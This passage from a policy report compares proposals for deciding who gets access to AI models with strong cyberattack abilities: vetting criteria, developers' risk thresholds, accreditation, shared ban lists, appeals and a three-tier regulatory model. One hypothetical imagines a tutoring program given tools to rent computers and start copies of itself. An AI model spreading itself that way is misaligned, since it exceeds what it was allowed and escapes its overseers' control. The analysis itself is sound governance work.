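The first phase would take little work. Anthropic already publishes most of what a security firm needs to know. OpenAI would have to add a list of acceptable evidence, and a target time for decisions would help. Small applicants would benefit most, since a large company can ask its account manager what the developer wants. Competition authorities shouldn't object, because each developer would publish its own rules. Applicants would not have to hand over any more personal data.

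A company can publish criteria that tell applicants almost nothing, such as "We consider overall trustworthiness." One way to test published criteria would be to give them to a few outsiders, along with ten invented applications, and ask which ones the developer would accept. If the outsiders couldn't predict most of the decisions, the criteria would be too vague. Hurel asks what recourse people have when they are denied access, but the first phase of her proposal doesn't include any.

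Responsible Advanced Access, the Comcast authors' proposal in the Aspen Digital paper, would go further. They want a public framework to answer five questions about early access to models with advanced cyber skills:

| Question | Their answer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose disruption would harm the country, or whose technology is especially likely to yield useful findings | How much harm is enough |
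| What must participants do? | Protect the access, test in a structured way, share lessons promptly and coordinate with peers | What happens to those without the staff |
| How does access widen? | In phases, so that repairs can start early | The order and length of the phases |
| Who convenes the participants? | Existing US bodies, such as the standards agency NIST or industry sector councils | Which one |
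| Who defines the rules? | The rules should cover permitted use, misuse, enforcement and penalties | Who writes them |

The answer to the last question describes the rules but doesn't say who would write them. None of the five questions covers what an organisation can do if it is rejected, although the paper recommends penalties for participants who misuse their access.

These proposals are based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. That approach works well for the individual flaws an AI model finds, but less well for the model's ability to find them, which remains after those flaws are fixed and can't itself be patched and then safely published. Early access to that ability loses its value when an equally skilled model becomes available to download, whether or not defenders have finished their repairs.

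Outsiders also have less bargaining power when they seek access to AI models than when they report software vulnerabilities. If a software maker ignores a report, the researcher can publish it, and that threat gave companies a reason to accept common rules. A bank or power company that is refused access to a model has no similar threat to make. Fair access rules are therefore less likely to emerge from practice alone. Developers would need some other reason to adopt them, such as a law, pressure from large customers or fear of worse rules from a government.

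The Comcast paper discusses who should pay, which the other proposals mostly neglect. When flaws are found faster, operators have to repair them faster, which raises their costs in the short term. Developers have to pay for oversight and security. The paper notes that governments eventually supported vulnerability disclosure with legal protection, institutions and sometimes money, and it predicts similar support here. Without funding, a rural water company might qualify because people depend on it, but then fail because it can't carry out the structured testing.

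Sector councils tend to represent established companies, so choosing one as convener could give those companies influence over whether a newcomer gets the same tools. Two of the four authors have chaired committees of the communications sector's council. Participants would also share lessons with competitors, so they would need a way to describe a weakness without exposing their own networks or customers' data.

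### Common tests for models

Developers have agreed more on how to judge which models are dangerous than on how to judge which users to trust. In 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

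The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cybersecurity thresholds of the Forum's six members as they stood in January. These are shortened versions, leaving out the lowest and highest levels where a company has several:

| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
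| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network automatically, or exploit critical new flaws before defenders can fix them |
| Microsoft | Give someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
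| OpenAI | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |

The two recurring ideas are a model that lets non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks and one that attacks without human help. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus but admits that companies haven't defined words such as "significant" and "meaningful".

The differences could affect decisions. A model that let a novice shut down poorly defended water companies using publicly known flaws would probably reach Microsoft's threshold. It wouldn't reach either of Meta's, because one requires a well-protected target and the other requires new flaws.

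The companies don't use a common test either. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that members have cited. Seven each appear in only one company's documents. The other two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each appear in those of three of the six companies, and SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary programming. Companies also give their models different tools and instructions during tests, which makes the results hard to compare. In biology, BioTIER comes closer to a common test, though it measures what models refuse to answer.

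Such agreement can also be short-lived. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no capability level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August. A formal standard might hold companies to their thresholds for longer. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, cites a draft at the US standards body INCITS for managing the risks of frontier AI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

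Even a perfect common test would only help developers decide when to restrict a model, not whom to admit. On admission, the Frontier Model Forum mostly describes difficulties. People can forge credentials, affiliations change, trusted organisations employ dishonest people, and checking applicants by hand is slow. Smaller organisations may lack the resources to meet strict requirements and so lose access to something useful. The Forum doesn't propose a common solution to these problems, and none of the titles in its *Publications* list, which runs to 31 July 2026, concerns shared vetting or credentials.

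### Credentials that more than one developer accepts

A firm with a recognised credential could prove its competence once instead of sending the same contracts and certificates to every developer. CREST, an international membership body for security firms, already accredits companies and has begun to cover their use of AI.

CREST launched an AI charter on 9 July 2026 with nine principles and 73 founding signatories, about a tenth of its members (Poireault, 2026, *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*). SecurityBrief later reported more than 100 signatories. Signatories agree to tell clients when they use AI, keep records that others can check and leave a qualified person in charge. The charter covers how firms treat their clients and doesn't entitle anyone to access a model. CREST describes it as a voluntary commitment to support the principles, so a signature is weak evidence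 about a firm's conduct.

The accreditations are more useful. Firms have been able to ask CREST for an independent assessment of their use of AI since 28 July, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Crest launches additional cyber security AI standard* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* covers the first firms to pass the standard for AI-assisted penetration testing. CREST says the standard gives assurance that firms use AI in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way. OpenAI and Anthropic check authorisation least, so this credential could give them evidence that a passport or a list of discovered flaws doesn't.

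Anthropic already accepts accreditation from a body like CREST as one of its proofs for Red Team Access. OpenAI publishes no list of accepted evidence, so a firm can't know how much the same certificate would count there. Mutual recognition, in which one developer's approval would count with another, is further off. The researcher whom Anthropic approved instantly failed OpenAI's check several times, and Anthropic's approval brought no visible benefit there.

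Accreditation would make a poor compulsory requirement. Less developed organisations may need up to four years to reach full accreditation through CREST's staged route, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*. Open-weight models would probably overtake today's restricted ones several times in that period. Company accreditation also doesn't help independent bug hunters. Anthropic's rules avoid most of this problem because small firms can submit other evidence instead.

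Credentials could improve privacy by letting one body check a tester's identity, training and client reports, then tell each developer only that the tester had passed. That body would hold the only copy of the documents, instead of each developer holding its own, but a breach there would expose every tester's documents. The body would also need to withdraw credentials quickly, because a tester may leave their employer after being certified.

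### A shared list of barred users

The Forum's members already have a channel they could use to warn each other about users they ban. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, all six signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The Frontier Model Forum defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Its examples include "potential threat actors", which might cover some banned users. But an approved customer who used GPT-6 Cyber to attack a hospital would have misused the model without necessarily manipulating it or gaining unauthorised access. The Forum's published descriptions don't mention a list of barred users or rejected applicants. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged information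 about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards), and that the Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies.

Antitrust law makes it harder for developers to share a list of people than a list of jailbreaks. Rivals can usually develop safety standards together, but an agreement not to serve a particular customer may be an illegal boycott. The risk is greater because OpenAI and Anthropic sell security products, and some applicants compete with them. The Forum says its system ensures compliance with antitrust law. But in June 2026 Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what security information they could share under antitrust and export-control law, which suggests that they were unsure of the limits.

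Developers could reduce the legal risk by sharing evidence and deciding separately what to do about it. If Anthropic found a forged company certificate, it could send OpenAI the details that revealed the forgery. OpenAI would check its own applicants and reach its own conclusion. Hurel and colleagues suggest the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies use to coordinate against terrorist material, as a model for exchanging information about threats to access.

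Sharing names is more sensitive than sharing technical details. A penetration tester whose account was stolen might be banned by mistake. At one company that would be a nuisance, but on a shared list it could end their career. A fair list would notify the people on it, let them correct mistakes, and drop old entries, although a spy who is notified will apply under a different name. It would also separate proven abuse from ordinary rejection, since many rejected applicants have done nothing wrong.

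### An appeal outside the company

None of these proposals includes a worked-out appeals process for rejected applicants. The earlier example, in which a check rejected 796 honest people and 45 malicious ones, shows why designing one is difficult. Malicious people made up 0.5% of all applicants but more than 5% of those rejected, so an appeal panel would see a much higher proportion of malicious applicants than the original reviewers did.

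If everyone who was rejected appealed, and the panel admitted 60% of the honest people and 10% of the malicious ones, about 478 more honest people would get in. So would four or five more malicious ones, nearly doubling the five that the original check had missed. Allowing appeals is worthwhile only if the harm from one malicious user is less than about 106 times the benefit from one honest user. Appeals like this might therefore be suitable for access to malware analysis, but not for access to assistance with dangerous pathogens.

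A narrower appeal would be safer. The panel would decide only whether the developer had made a factual mistake or ignored its own published criteria, and if so, would send the case back for a new decision. It could review the developer's fraud evidence in confidence, so that attackers learned nothing from it. This kind of appeal would have suited the approved users who lost Daybreak Blue in August through an error that OpenAI admitted. It would not help a bug hunter whom the criteria exclude, because the developer would have applied them correctly.

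Several developers could share one panel, which would cost each of them less and let the panel build up experience. It should also create fewer competition problems than joint vetting, because it would review decisions that each company had already made on its own. Appeals would need to be free or nearly free for individuals, since fees would especially deter the people most likely to suffer from a mistake.

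### A common decision-maker

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take the main decisions away from developers altogether. They want national AI safety institutes or similar bodies to put every AI system in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Can people download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
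| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Registered users, with checks that tighten as capability rises | Sometimes |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with identity checks and full records | No |

The regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability (*C*), how independently it acts (*A*), the consequences in the field where people use it (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating determines the tier:

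*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>}

If a company gave a modest tutoring program tools to rent computers and start copies of itself, the program might rate 1 for capability, field and use but 3 for independence. The highest rating sets the tier, so the tutor would be in the same tier as Mythos. This rule is cautious because a low rating on one scale can't offset a high one on another, but it also means that a single doubtful rating can determine the tier.

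Within a tier, the regulator would limit how widely a system could spread. Toh and Jain express this limit as a number from 0 (no access) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). The limit falls as capability, independence and possible consequences rise, and it reaches 0 at a level of capability they think nobody should build. Better evidence of safety raises the limit. Toh and Jain give no formula for it and describe the curves in their diagrams as illustrative, so two regulators could apply their framework and set very different limits.

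The *S* scale would also need more work because it combines a system's declared use, which can push it into a higher tier, with its demonstrated safety, which widens access. A hospital system with an excellent safety record should score high in one sense and low in the other.

A larger difficulty is that Toh and Jain's proposal classifies systems, while OpenAI and Anthropic often offer the same system with different safeguards. The proposal uses training compute to set a minimum tier, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took the same compute to train because they share an underlying model. Applied strictly, the rules would probably put both in the top tier and bar the general public from using Fable 5. A regulator could avoid this by rating the filtered version separately, but it would then have to judge how well the filters work.

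Toh and Jain compare their proposed international standards body to the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Equipment makers follow those standards because otherwise their products can't communicate with everyone else's. But a developer that ignored an access tier would still have a working product, and possibly more customers. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish the weights of powerful models anyway. Moonshot did so in November with a model that matched Mythos 5.

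Having a public body decide who gets access would largely remove the danger of rival developers agreeing on whom to refuse. It would also increase the amount of personal data held, because the upper two tiers require identified users and records of use. Toh and Jain set out criteria for rating systems but not for vetting the organisations that apply to use them, and they include no way to appeal. Individuals would have no clear way into the top tier.

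Put to the same tests, the proposals and the arrangements already in force compare as follows:

| | Status | Who decides on access | Criteria that applicants can read | Appeal against refusal | Small applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUSI taskforce's matrix and pillars | Proposed | Each developer | Risk ratings, no pass mark | None | Security assessment and screening |
| Hurel's minimum disclosure | Proposed | Each developer or government | Yes | Not in the first phase | Little cost, clear benefit |
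| Responsible Advanced Access | Proposed | Not settled | In outline | None | Demanding duties, perhaps with public funding |
| Forum members' thresholds | Adopted by each company separately | Each developer | For models, not for people | None | Forum acknowledges the burden |
| Forum's information-sharing | Adopted by six companies | Each developer | Not applicable | None published | Does not set entry requirements |
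| CREST's AI accreditation | Adopted by CREST | Each developer | Yes, for the accreditation | None against a developer | Up to four years for newer firms |
| Three-tier model | Proposed | Public bodies | For systems, not for users | None | Individuals lack a route to the top tier |

The US government already acts as a common decision-maker when it clears partners for early access to new models, but it has skipped most of the earlier steps. Hurel notes that "trusted partner", the executive order's term for these organisations, doesn't describe a level of access. She asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period officials and companies could agree on. She also asks whether the government's access covers only the capability under review, and whether anyone can revoke it. Officials could answer these questions and publish the requirements for partners without revealing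 how the NSA tests a model.
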